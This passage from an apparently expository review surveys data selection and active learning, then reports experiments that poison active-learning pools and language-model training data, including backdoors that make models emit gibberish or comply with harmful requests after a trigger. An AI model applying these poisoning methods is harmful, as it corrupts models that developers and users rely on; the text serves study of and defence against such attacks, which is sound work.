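This is good evidence that the composition of the pool matters, but it does not isolate the effect of collective outliers. If they made up 25–30% of the pool, they accounted for at most 60% of the removed half. The product is also low for samples that the model gets right from the start. For example, probabilities of 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00 give about 0.007, the same as for the bottle. Some of the gain may therefore have come from removing easy, redundant samples. The map also requires labels for the whole pool, so developers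 can use it to explain why active learning failed but not to reduce labelling costs.

### Hard samples are sometimes worth keeping

The same pattern appears in text, though more weakly. In natural language inference, a model reads two passages and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (Snijders, Kiela and Margatina, 2023) pooled 20,000 samples from each of three datasets (SNLI, ANLI and WANLI). Each selection method started with 500 labels and added 500 per round until it had 4,000. None consistently beat random selection, whether on test data from these three sources or on MNLI, a dataset outside the pool.

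The researchers then removed the quarter of the pool with the lowest $\mu \times \sigma$. On MNLI, one uncertainty-based method's lead over random selection grew from 1.2 to 3.6 percentage points. On the other three test sets, both uncertainty-based methods stayed within a point of random selection.

A second experiment shows the danger of removing all hard samples. Snijders and colleagues trained models on 4,000 samples chosen by difficulty. Easy and medium samples gave 86.0% accuracy on SNLI, while the two hardest groups gave 33.6%, about the same as guessing among three answers. But on ANLI, the most difficult of the sources, medium and hard samples gave 39.1%, compared with 36.9% for easy and medium ones. The hardest samples in SNLI and WANLI often had a wrong label or no clear answer, whereas those in ANLI more often required difficult inferences, such as working out an age from a date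 of birth. A filter that uses difficulty alone would discard the samples that require such inferences along with the mislabeled and ambiguous ones.

### Pools with irrelevant samples

Pools can also contain samples that are irrelevant to the task. Stojnić, Laskar and Tolias (2023), in *Training Ensembles with Inliers and Outliers for Semi-supervised Active Learning*, trained classifiers for 25 animal classes from the image dataset ImageNet. The pool had 500 images of each class, plus a varying number of images from 700 irrelevant classes. Each method could request 500 labels per round, and annotators marked irrelevant images as such.

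One of the methods, BADGE, combines uncertainty with diversity and makes no allowance for irrelevant images. Another, LfOSA, discards images that look irrelevant and picks those it can classify most confidently. The paper's own method trains five networks with an extra "irrelevant" class and picks the images on which their predictions differ most. The table gives accuracy after ten rounds.

| Irrelevant images in pool | Random | BADGE | LfOSA | Extra class and five networks |
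|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.5% | 68.6% | 63.1% | 67.6% |
| 50% | 61.3% | 61.9% | 61.9% | 66.2% |
| 80% | 53.3% | 55.1% | 60.1% | 63.0% |
| 90% | 51.7% | 49.1% | 57.9% | 62.1% |

When 90% of the pool is irrelevant, random selection uses about 450 of every 500 labels on irrelevant images, so a selector that avoids them can do much better. In a clean pool, the possible improvement is much smaller. LfOSA does worse than random selection there, although it selects the highest proportion of relevant images in the mixed pools. The images it can classify most confidently are relevant, but the model has little left to learn from them.

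The networks selected far fewer irrelevant images when they had the extra class, even without a separate filter. Without the class, they disagreed about many of these images and so selected them. A version that also trained on the model's own predicted labels for unlabelled images did better still, reaching 65.2% in the 90% pool, but part of that gain comes from the additional training data rather than from selection.

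This remedy works because annotators can see that a photograph is irrelevant. It is harder to apply to collective outliers because annotators usually cannot tell that a question is too hard for the model.

### Selecting by reducible loss

When labels are available, a selector can score samples by their loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the given label. As with EL2N, a high score can mean that a sample is hard but worth learning or that its label is wrong. Samples unlike anything the model will be used on also score high.

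Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, instead look for the sample that would most reduce the loss on a holdout set, which is data from the same source that the main model does not train on. Trying out every candidate would be far too slow. Using Bayes' rule, they show that the best candidate is the one with the largest gap between two losses on its own label: that of the current model, and that of a model that has also trained on the holdout set. They then approximate the second model with one trained only on the holdout set:

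$$\text{reducible loss}(x, y) = L[y \mid x; D_t] - L[y \mid x; D_{ho}]$$

Here $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to label $y$, $D_t$ is the data the current model has trained on so far, and $D_{ho}$ is the holdout set. The second term estimates the loss that would remain even after learning from other data.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small helper model on the holdout set and record its loss on every training sample.
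2. At each training step, draw a large random batch and subtract the helper's loss from the current model's loss on each sample.
3. Update the model using only the samples with the largest differences, by default the top 10% of the batch.

The table shows how this works for three of the marketplace's photographs.

| Photograph | Probability of given label (current model, helper) | Current loss | Helper's loss | Reducible loss |
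|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife, not yet learnt | 0.40, 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.11 | **0.81** |
| Book, already learnt | 0.98, 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Toy, mislabelled "banned" | 0.05, 0.04 | **3.00** | 3.22 | −0.22 |

A selector that chooses high-loss samples picks the mislabelled toy, but ranking by reducible loss puts it last because the helper model can't predict its label either.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this on the image dataset CIFAR-100 after changing 10% of the labels at random. Final accuracy was 60% with reducible loss, 50% with random batches and 4% with high-loss selection. They also used Clothing-1M, a set of over a million clothing photographs from the web, many of them mislabeled. One network needed 30 epochs to reach 69% accuracy with random batches but only 2 with reducible loss, and its final accuracy rose from 70% to 72%. Averaged over several networks, reducible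 loss matched the best accuracy of random batches in 18 times fewer training steps. Computation fell by only a factor of 2.7, because the method also has to score many samples that it never trains on.

The helper model can be weak. On Clothing-1M, it was trained on a tenth of the data, with the same unreliable labels, and was only about 62% accurate. The method needs a label for every candidate, so it can speed up training but cannot be used to choose which samples to label. It also relies on errors being unpredictable. If the holdout set contains the same systematic error as the training data, the helper learns the error too, and the affected samples can score well.

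### Selecting instruction data for language models

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison with random selection for language models, in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They compared nine ways of choosing instruction data, two of them random, from a pool of 5.8 million records and from a random subset of 200,000. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection and averaged its scores on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and general chat.

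The best method, RDS+, needs a few example queries for each target task. It runs every record and query through a language model, averages the model's internal representations with more weight on later words, and selects the records most similar to the queries. The table compares RDS+ with some other methods. In the first two columns, each method selected a separate set of 10,000 records for each test. In the third, each selected one set of 326,000 records for all seven tests.

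| Selector | 10,000 of 200,000 | 10,000 of 5.8 million | 326,000 of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS (gradient influence) | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| RDS+ | **46.4** | **50.5** | **50.9** |

On average, perplexity and IFD did worse than random selection, and worse still when they had more data to choose from. This is probably because a larger pool contains more extreme samples, so a selector that rewards the wrong property can find more of them. Results also varied widely by task. With 326,000 records, IFD scored 57.4 on a chat test where random selection scored 43.2, but only 17.0 on a reading-comprehension test where random selection scored 87.9.

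RDS+ needed only 6% of the records to match the result of training on the entire pool. It also beat human experts' mixture of the same sources, which scored 49.5. However, its queries came from the same distributions as the tests, an advantage that random selection lacked. With queries from a different chat benchmark, Arena Hard, it still scored 50.4, but with ordinary user conversations as queries it scored 47.8, about the same as random selection. On a newer pool, Arena Hard queries gave 67.3, far below the 74.7 for random selection, while queries matched to the tests gave 76.1. A developer who can describe the target task well can therefore gain much more from this kind of selection.

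Selection also takes computing time. Ivison and colleagues estimate that scoring a pool of $P$ records with RDS+ takes $P/(3D)$ times as much computation as training on the $D$ selected ones. For the full pool, that is about 190 times as much when selecting 10,000 records and about 6 times as much when selecting 326,000. Scoring the pool and training on 326,000 selected records takes as much computation as training on roughly 2.3 million random ones. When they took the computation for scoring into account, they found RDS+ worthwhile only if it selected about 326,000 records or more. LESS needs even more computation, too much for them to run it on the full pool. A smaller scoring model would reduce the computation RDS+ needs. In a separate test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters selected data almost as well as one with 7 billion, with average scores of 61.9 and 63.0.

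### When random selection is hard to beat

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned two language models on between 1% and 75% of three question-answering datasets, selecting the data either at random or using five difficulty scores. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. They argue that this is because a random sample tends to contain each kind of data in the same proportion as the pool.

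They then grouped the samples into clusters and measured how far each selection's distribution over the clusters differed from that of the full dataset. Random selections differed least. Across methods and budgets, selections that differed more tended to have lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. This does not prove that poor coverage lowered accuracy, but results from a selector designed for coverage give that explanation some support. The selector makes as many clusters as the budget allows and draws one random sample from each. It roughly matched random selection on the three datasets, as one would expect if random selection already covered them well.

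On more varied data, coverage-based selection had an advantage over random selection. Pandia and colleagues used 50,000 records from Tülu 3, a mixture of many kinds of instruction data. Training on 10% of them gave 62.7% on a broad knowledge test with coverage-based selection and 61.6% with random selection, while training on all 50,000 gave 62.2%. On a coding test, however, random selection scored higher at a 5% budget (36.5% to 31.8%), while coverage-based selection scored higher at 25% (40.2% to 37.5%). Choosing the most difficult sample in each cluster did not improve on choosing one at random. Four of the five difficulty scores also require training on the full dataset first, which can cancel out the savings from training on less data.

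Researchers often compare a selector with training on the full dataset, but beating the full dataset can be weak evidence that a selector works, because random subsets sometimes do too. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that models trained on a selected 10% of the data beat full-data models on nearly every evaluation. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) tested random subsets of 10,000 records from pools of 52,000 to 100,000. Compared with training on the full pool, one model scored 0.7 to 2.7 points higher and the other 1.1 to 1.6 points lower. *H-MSAE* (2026) reports a stronger result. Its selector, which combines quality with coverage, chose 50,000 of 939,000 Tülu 3 records and beat both random selection and the full pool at three model sizes.

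Random selection is therefore hardest to beat when the pool is already relevant and balanced, or when scoring a large pool counts against a small training budget. It is easier to beat when much of the pool is irrelevant or when the developer has good examples of the target task.

### Filtering pretraining data

Developers commonly use a classifier to filter the web text that language models learn from before fine-tuning. They train the classifier to distinguish a small, trusted reference set from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that most resemble the reference set. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* tested this method by training models with 350 million parameters on filtered web text. For most reference sets, keeping a smaller fraction of the text improved accuracy on a question-answering benchmark.

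The same filtering often made the models worse at predicting the reference set itself. The classifier scores a page by how much more likely it is to come from the reference set than from the web, so it favours pages unlike ordinary web text, even if they are not typical of the reference set. The choice of reference set also matters. For French, *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) found that a classifier trained on one popular set of examples improved benchmark results, while one trained on another did no better than no filtering.

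These gains may not last as computing budgets grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested five filters on 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The filters kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the tokens. Models of various sizes were trained on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, often for many passes over the data. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when computation was limited, but with enough computation, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on it than on any filtered version.

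Repetition probably explains the difference from the earlier result. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* always kept enough text to avoid repeating any. In Mohri and colleagues' experiment, training on 10 billion tokens takes about 15 passes through the unfiltered text but around 700 through the strictest selection, by which point the model has little left to learn from it. They estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, using no filter could become the best choice at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. A trillion-parameter model would reach that only after almost 700 passes through the pool, so filtering remains useful at more ordinary budgets.

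Junk text also did little harm to large models. Mohri and colleagues added documents made of random letters and documents whose words they had shuffled. These made small models worse, but the harm shrank as models grew. With enough training, a model with 330 million parameters even improved when moderate amounts of shuffled text were added, perhaps because it could still learn which words tend to occur together. The researchers caution that the same may not hold for false statements that look just like high-quality text. They did not find large amounts of such text in Common Crawl.

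## Experiments that attack active learning

Active learning selects samples for labeling when the current model is uncertain about them or they differ from the data it was trained on. An attacker can add more such samples to the unlabeled pool than it would normally contain. Researchers have tested this mostly on small image classifiers. Their experiments differ in what the attacker knows, who controls the labels, and whether the tampering happens before or after selection, which may explain why some of the results seem to conflict.

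### Samples on the decision boundary

An attacker who knows a classifier's decision boundary can place samples on it, and uncertainty sampling will pick them first. According to *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), an early attack of this kind worked if the annotators gave these samples somewhat noisy labels. Miller, Hu and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Learning* (2017) that an attacker can do harm even when the annotators label every sample honestly.

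The experiments used a linear classifier to separate two classes. One test used points from two overlapping Gaussian clusters, and the other used images of handwritten fives and sixes. In both, the learner started with 10 labelled samples and a pool of 190, and requested one label per round. The attacker could see all the data and the classifier's current boundary. In each round, the attacker added one sample that lay on the boundary and was likely to teach the model as little as possible.

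Uncertainty sampling picked the attacker's sample every time, so the model learned from nothing else after its first 10 labels. With the Gaussian clusters, this tilted the decision boundary and raised the error for about 15 rounds. The harm then faded because the boundary was nearly right by then, and correctly labelled samples on it helped refine it. With the digits, which have 784 pixels each, the attack delayed learning for much longer.

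As a defence, Miller and colleagues tried choosing the selection rule at random in each round. With probability $p$, the learner picked the sample with the highest *expected utility*, and otherwise it picked the most uncertain one. The expected utility of a sample $x$ is

$$U(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, A(x, y)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the current model's probability for label $y$, and $A(x, y)$ is the average probability, over all samples, that the model would give to the correct label after training on $x$ with label $y$. For unlabelled samples, the learner estimates this average from the current model's predictions.

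The attacker chose samples with low expected utility, so selection by expected utility tended to pass over them. Of the mixtures, the one with $p = 0.75$, which used uncertainty sampling for about a quarter of the labels, reduced error fastest under attack. Without an attack, mixtures with $p$ between 0.25 and 0.75 performed similarly. Expected utility alone was less accurate, partly because it picked too many samples from one class. Miller and colleagues also suggest mixing uncertainty sampling with random choice, but the results they report are for mixtures with expected utility. Random choice alone withstood the attack on the digits but learned less well than the other methods when there was no attack.

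The defence would be hard to use with a large network because calculating expected utility means retraining the model for every candidate and every possible label, or 380 times in the first round of this small test. The test also used an attacker that did not adapt to the new rule. The attack has a weakness too, since some of its digit images look like a five printed over a six. A person might refuse to label them, but the simulated annotator, a classifier trained on the full dataset, always gave a label.

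### Attacks through pretrained features

Developers with few labels often train only a small classifier on top of a pretrained feature extractor, a network that turns each image or recording into a list of features. Many of these extractors are public. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) assumes an attacker who knows the extractor but not the classifier or the selection rule.

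The attacker altered 500 samples slightly so that the extractor computed almost the same features for all of them. People would still see or hear ten different classes, so honest annotators would give ten different labels to samples that the classifier cannot tell apart. The classifier cannot learn to predict these labels, so it stays uncertain however many of the samples it trains on. The poisoned samples behave much like the naturally occurring collective outliers in visual question answering.

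The learner started with 20 clean labelled samples and used entropy to select 500 more. The table compares one-layer and two-layer classifiers on two image datasets and a set of spoken commands.

| Data | Layers | Poison selected at random | Poison selected by entropy | Accuracy, clean pool | Accuracy, poisoned pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 images | 1 | 12.6% | 100% | 86.2% | 34.7% |
| STL-10 images | 2 | 12.6% | 86.0% | 84.4% | 70.0% |
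| CIFAR-10 images | 1 | 1.3% | 100% | 43.2% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 2 | 1.3% | 83.2% | 42.8% | 34.1% |
| Spoken commands | 1 | 1.6% | 100% | 25.2% | 14.3% |
| Spoken commands | 2 | 1.6% | 99.8% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

With a one-layer classifier, the selector chose only poisoned samples. On CIFAR-10, this raised the poisoning rate from 1.3% before selection to 100% among the selected samples, an enrichment of about 77 times.

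The poisoned samples may have lowered accuracy by misleading the classifier, but they also used up labels that would otherwise have gone to clean samples. A model with only 20 clean samples would probably be inaccurate even without poison. The two-layer classifier on STL-10 selected about 70 clean images as well and was twice as accurate as the one-layer version, which suggests that the wasted labels account for part of the damage. The waste itself also harms a developer who pays for each label.

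Müller and Böttinger found that training the extractor along with the classifier cancelled the attack completely, because the extractor learned to tell the altered samples apart. However, this takes much more computation and requires more labels than a developer has in the early rounds. It can also make the model overfit when the dataset is small.

### Getting altered images past human annotators

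Both of these experiments used simulated annotators. Double-Cross, a backdoor attack from 2021, was also tested with human annotators. It targets a stream-based learner that sends an image to annotators if the image's margin is below a threshold. An outside attacker can submit images and query the model. In the grey-box version, the attacker knows the selection rule and sees the model's class probabilities. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the predicted class.

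The attacker queries the model repeatedly and uses its answers to design a trigger that is faint but leaves the model uncertain. Mendez (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, criticises the attack for needing a lot of computation and puts the number of queries at up to 520,000. A provider that limits or monitors queries could make the attack much harder.

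On the image dataset ImageNet, the attack success rate was above 90%, although altered images made up less than 0.1% of the training data. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. The black-box version was less successful on smaller images, averaging 68% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The attacker raised the success rate by making the trigger stronger at test time than in the training images. The trigger needs to be faint only during training, because people label the training images but may never look at the images that a deployed model classifies.

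The test with people used Amazon SageMaker, a cloud service that can pass images to paid crowd workers for labelling. The researchers attacked their own model, so they did not put other customers at risk. By default, SageMaker sent an image to workers if its margin was below 0.5. All the altered images qualified, as expected, because the attacker had designed them for a stricter threshold of 0.3.

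The workers labelled 1,000 images, 210 of which had been altered. Three workers saw each image and chose between five classes and "unsure". Altered images received the attacker's intended label 98.1% of the time, and clean images received the correct label 99.1% of the time.

As in any clean-label attack, the label the attacker wanted was the correct one, so the workers had not made a mistake. They were not told to look for tampering, so the test does not measure how many of them could have noticed it. The five classes, which included a motorhome, a breed of dog and an owl, were also easy to tell apart. The researchers did not retrain a model on the workers' labels, so the evidence that these images implant a backdoor comes from the earlier simulations.

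### Poison optimised for the selector

Zhi and colleagues measured in the most detail how selection affects poisoned samples. Their attack, ALA, targets a deployed model that has to adapt to new conditions. They built the candidate pool by adding blur, noise and other distortions to test images, and kept only the versions that the model misclassified. The learner then selected 1% of the pool in each of ten rounds, for a total of 10%.

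The attacker can read the model's parameters just before the first selection and alters 0.5% or 1% of the pool, choosing only images of the class that the attacker wants the trigger to produce. In the basic version, the attacker adds a trigger to images that already have high entropy. In the optimised version, the attacker also adjusts the images to make the model more uncertain about them.

The table gives the final results for CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or about 50 images in a pool of 10,000. The trigger is a faint wave pattern across the image.

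| Selector | Poison selected, basic | Poison selected, optimised | Attack success, basic | Attack success, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |

At a 10% budget, a survival rate of 89.4% means an enrichment of about 8.9, close to the maximum of 10. The basic attack already had an enrichment of 2.9, so optimisation roughly tripled it. Margin selection picked much less of the optimised poison, probably because the attacker had optimised for entropy, and a high-entropy image does not always have a small margin.

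Nearly all the optimised poison entered in the first round. Entropy sampling selected about 45 poisoned images in that round's batch of about 100, and almost none afterwards. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the first round of training moved the decision boundary, so the remaining poisoned images no longer looked uncertain. An attacker with an outdated copy of the model might therefore be much less successful.

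One test image in ten presumably belongs to the attacker's target class already, so a model without a backdoor would have an attack success rate of about 10%. The attack raised the rate slightly above that baseline with random selection and much further with entropy. In a control run, the researchers forced all the poisoned images into the first batch, and the attack success rate was 46.0%. The optimised attack therefore did about as well with entropy or least confidence as it would have with guaranteed selection.

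The share of poison selected correlated with attack success at 0.70 across rounds and levels of optimisation. The measurements come from successive rounds of the same runs, so they are not independent, and the relationship is less certain than the reported $p$ < 0.001 implies.

### Why the headline figure overstates the role of selection

The paper's abstract reports an attack success rate of up to 94%. That figure comes from SVHN at a 1% poisoning rate, where the attack succeeded 84.4% of the time even with random selection. Random selection kept only 11% of the poisoned samples, but on this dataset that was enough to implant the backdoor. Most of the 94% therefore reflects how easily the model learned the trigger, and the selector added only about 10 percentage points.

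In other settings, the attack usually failed although most or all of the poison was in the training set. With a second type of trigger on SVHN, attack success stayed at about 10% even when the researchers forced all the poison into the first batch. On CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, entropy sampling selected 81.0% of the optimised images with this trigger, but attack success was only 25.0%, compared with 55.1% in the forced run. The changes that made the model less certain about the images may have weakened the trigger. If so, helping more poisoned samples survive selection also makes each one less effective.

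Uncertainty-based selection can also avoid poison. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, entropy-based selection picked 2.0% of the basic poison with the second trigger, while random selection picked 12.8%. The trigger had probably made the model more confident about these images. When the attacker optimised the poison with the selector in mind, entropy-based selection picked 62.2%.

Poisoning had little effect on accuracy, so normal monitoring would not have revealed it. The benefits of uncertainty-based selection were uneven. In the runs with the wave-pattern trigger, a 0.5% poisoning rate and full optimisation, accuracy on the clean images in the CIFAR-10 pool was 55.2% with entropy and 57.8% with random selection. On Fashion-MNIST, entropy did better, with 52.5% against 50.1%. On CIFAR-10, random selection would have been both safer and slightly more accurate.

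Zhi and colleagues used the datasets' own labels instead of human annotators, so they did not test whether people would notice the alterations. They also did not test diversity-based selectors. An attack on those would have to make poisoned samples look unlike the labelled data, rather than make the model uncertain about them.

### What the attacker needs to know

ALA's advantage disappeared when the attacker optimised the images on a substitute for the victim's model. Entropy and the other uncertainty scores then selected about as much poison as random choice did, and attack success fell to about the same level as with random choice. This happened even when the substitute had the same architecture and differed only in its random starting parameters. Standard techniques for making attacks transfer between models, such as optimising against several at once, did not help.

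This is probably because two models can be equally accurate but uncertain about different images. An image on one model's decision boundary may be well inside a class for the other. A developer might defend against the attack by scoring the pool with a separate model that outsiders can't inspect or query, though Zhi and colleagues did not test this.

Keeping the model secret would not stop every attack. Müller and Böttinger's attacker never saw the classifier, but the altered samples had the same features for any classifier built on the known extractor. The samples were uncertain because their labels conflicted, so the attack did not depend on the exact position of one classifier's boundary. Double-Cross did not need the model's parameters either, because the attacker could learn about the model's boundary through queries. Secrecy is therefore most useful if the developer also limits queries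 and avoids relying on a fixed public extractor.

### Tampering after selection

Mendez's thesis does not contradict these results, although it found that poisoning confident samples was more effective than poisoning uncertain ones. The learner always selected the samples about which it was least confident, and in the main experiments the attacker tampered with a few of them after selection. "Certainty" refers to how the attacker chose which of the selected samples to alter.

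An attacker could be in this position if the developer outsources labelling or data collection. In most of the experiments, the attacker could change the labels as well as the images. Mendez tested three network designs on handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% or 5% of each selected batch. Altering the samples the model was most confident about usually worked best, followed by random samples and then those it was least confident about. For one network on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was about 90% with the samples the model was most confident about and under 10% with those it was least confident about.

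Mendez suggests that the model learns confident samples more firmly and so retains the trigger in them. The false labels could also explain the result. If a clear picture of a three has the label "seven", only the trigger can account for the label, whereas the model can learn an ambiguous picture as a strange seven and ignore the trigger. In a clean-label attack, the effect could be reversed, because a clear picture already explains its correct label. The result therefore may not apply to ALA, whose poisoned images all have correct labels.

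The thesis also tested clean-label attacks after selection, in which the attacker could alter only the selected images that already belonged to the target class. There were often too few of these to reach the intended poisoning rate. A 5% rate on 1,500 selected images requires altering 75, but the traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes, so an evenly balanced batch would contain only about 35 images of the target class.

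One experiment that bears on selection is Mendez's comparison of poisoning the pool before selection with poisoning the selected batch at the same rate. If selection were unrelated to poisoning, both attacks would put the same number of poisoned samples into training on average. Poisoning before selection was less successful and less consistent, which Mendez attributes to the learner leaving out some of the poisoned samples. The attacker did not design the samples to look uncertain, so the result is closer to the basic poison on Fashion-MNIST than to ALA's optimised version. However, attack success is only indirect evidence of how much poison the learner selected.

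### A malicious annotator

Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, report that their active learner resisted an attack that defeated random selection. The test used 3,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and frogs, labelled by eleven annotators. Ten made mistakes on 5% of images, and the eleventh, the main threat, deliberately labelled airplanes as frogs.

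With random selection and no checks on the labels, accuracy stayed between 44% and 52%, about the same as guessing. The proposed method reached 89% with about a third of the images. It differed from the baseline in several ways:

- It selected images far from those already labelled, taking some from each cluster of the data.
- It added slightly altered copies of labelled images to the training set.
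- After each round, it measured accuracy on a trusted set that the attacker could not see.
- If accuracy fell by more than a set amount, three other annotators relabelled the new images, and the method discarded any image on which they disagreed.

The last two steps deal directly with false labels. If three honest annotators each mislabel 5% of images, they all give the same wrong label on only about one image in 8,000. They all give the correct label about 86% of the time, so the check would discard about 14% of the images it examined. A learner that selected samples at random could use the same checks. The experiment did not test each part separately, so it does not show that image selection made the method robust.

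The baseline result is also surprising. If the eleven annotators shared the work equally, the dishonest one would have mislabelled only about 9% of the airplanes, in addition to the honest mistakes. That seems too few to lower a two-class classifier's accuracy to chance, so something else in the set-up may have contributed.

Lin and colleagues also tested a targeted attack that placed altered images with correct labels in the pool. The two methods had similar accuracy, but the proposed one needed about half as many labels. A targeted attack barely changes overall accuracy, so this comparison does not show whether either method protected the targeted images. Lin and colleagues describe uncertainty-based selection as more vulnerable to such attacks than random selection, because poisoned samples tend to lie near the decision boundary.

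*Corruption Robust Active Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) is a theoretical study of stream-based active learning in which an adversary decides whether to corrupt each label before the learner sees the sample. For a mild class of corruptions, a slightly more cautious version of a standard algorithm needs almost as few labels as with clean data. With unrestricted corruption, the same algorithm can fail.

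### Why the results differ

The table sets out the differences that seem to matter most.

| Experiment | What the attacker controls | What the attacker knows | When the tampering happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Unlabelled samples | All data and the current boundary | Before selection |
| Müller and Böttinger | Unlabelled samples | The feature extractor | Before selection |
| Double-Cross | Unlabelled samples | The model's answers to queries | Before selection |
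| Zhi and colleagues | Unlabelled samples | The model's parameters | Before selection |
| Mendez, main experiments | Selected samples and usually their labels | The model's structure and training process | After selection |
| Lin and colleagues, labelling attack | One annotator's labels | Which images are airplanes | During labelling |

In the first four experiments, the attacker used information about the model to make samples look uncertain, and the selector favoured them. Results were mixed when the attacker lacked useful information or ignored the selector. ALA's basic poison had an enrichment of 2.9 on CIFAR-10 with one trigger and 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST with another. Uncertainty sampling therefore does not inherently favour poison, but an informed attacker can exploit it by crafting samples that score as uncertain. Random selection has no score to exploit, but it can still let in enough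 poison to implant a backdoor, as it did on SVHN.

The last two experiments mainly test parts of the process other than the selection rule. The rule cannot prevent someone from changing the images or labels after the learner has chosen a batch. Protection at that stage has to come from controlling who can edit the data, or from checks such as relabelling.

### The conflict between novelty and safety

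Miller and colleagues argue that simple anomaly detection, which rejects samples that look abnormal, could stop many attacks on active learning because the attacker has to insert many unusual samples. They also point out that a system can have an "unknown" category, so neither the classifier nor an annotator has to force a strange sample into a known class.

But active learning is often meant to find unusual samples. When the marketplace's sellers begin to offer a new kind of product, the first photographs of it look abnormal to the classifier but are the most useful ones to train on. A strict filter would remove them along with the poison. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, the entire pool consisted of distorted images that the model got wrong, so rejecting everything unlike the original training data would have prevented the model from adapting at all. Similarly, Miller and colleagues kept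 some uncertainty sampling in their mixture because it is good at discovering classes that nobody has labelled yet.

Checking samples as a group may discard fewer useful samples than rejecting them one at a time. In the ALA experiment on CIFAR-10, about 45 of the first 100 selected images belonged to a single class, when an even split would give 10. Müller and Böttinger's poisoned samples had nearly identical features but ten different labels, which is rare in clean data. A developer could hold a batch with either pattern for inspection without discarding every unfamiliar sample. Clean data can also contain clusters, so someone would still have to decide which ones are suspicious.

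An attacker can also make a group of poisoned samples harder to detect by spreading it over several training rounds. In one Double-Cross test on ImageNet, 256 altered images in each of two training rounds gave a higher attack success rate than 512 in a single round. In another test, fainter triggers worked well when the attack continued over more rounds. Checking each batch separately could miss such an attack, and checking across many batches would require a record of which samples came from the same source.

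## Experiments that attack the selection of language-model data

### How few poisoned documents are enough

A selector that removes most of the poison can still leave enough to change a language model. Souly and colleagues measured how many poisoned documents this takes in pretraining. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

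The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack worked about equally well when the poisoned share was some 20 times smaller.

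Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In one, a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack success rate.

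All of these experiments put the poison directly into the training data, without a selection step. A filter that removed 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, the number with which the attack failed, though an attacker who expected this could plant more. Documents full of random tokens would probably also score badly on most quality filters. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes a different pretraining attack. A public quality classifier rated all of its poisoned samples as low quality, but the attack's designers had not tried to disguise them.

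The backdoors were also simple, and Souly and colleagues found that those planted in pretraining did not survive later fine-tuning. They regard the question as open because earlier work found that backdoors can persist in larger models.

The number of poisoned samples only roughly predicts how well an attack will work. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) found in *Pick Your Poison* that attack success ranged from 3% to 80% with the same number of poisoned samples, depending on which ones they used.

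An attack on fine-tuning can require far fewer than 250 poisoned samples. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned records to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. The poisoned records were meant to make a model mention something the attacker chose, such as a particular country, whenever it performed one task, such as writing a poem. Eleven of the 12 models did so more than 70% of the time in the setting where the attack worked best for each. The average rate across all models and settings was 38.8%. The models mentioned the attacker's choice in about 0.5% of their outputs on other tasks, and their scores on general tests changed by about one percentage point.

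### What the selectors measure

The main experiments on instruction data use four selectors. Each defines a valuable record differently, and that definition determines which poisoned records it selects.

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is a ratio of two losses. If $L(y \mid x)$ is a model's average loss per token on a response $y$ when it sees the instruction $x$, and $L(y)$ is its loss without the instruction, then

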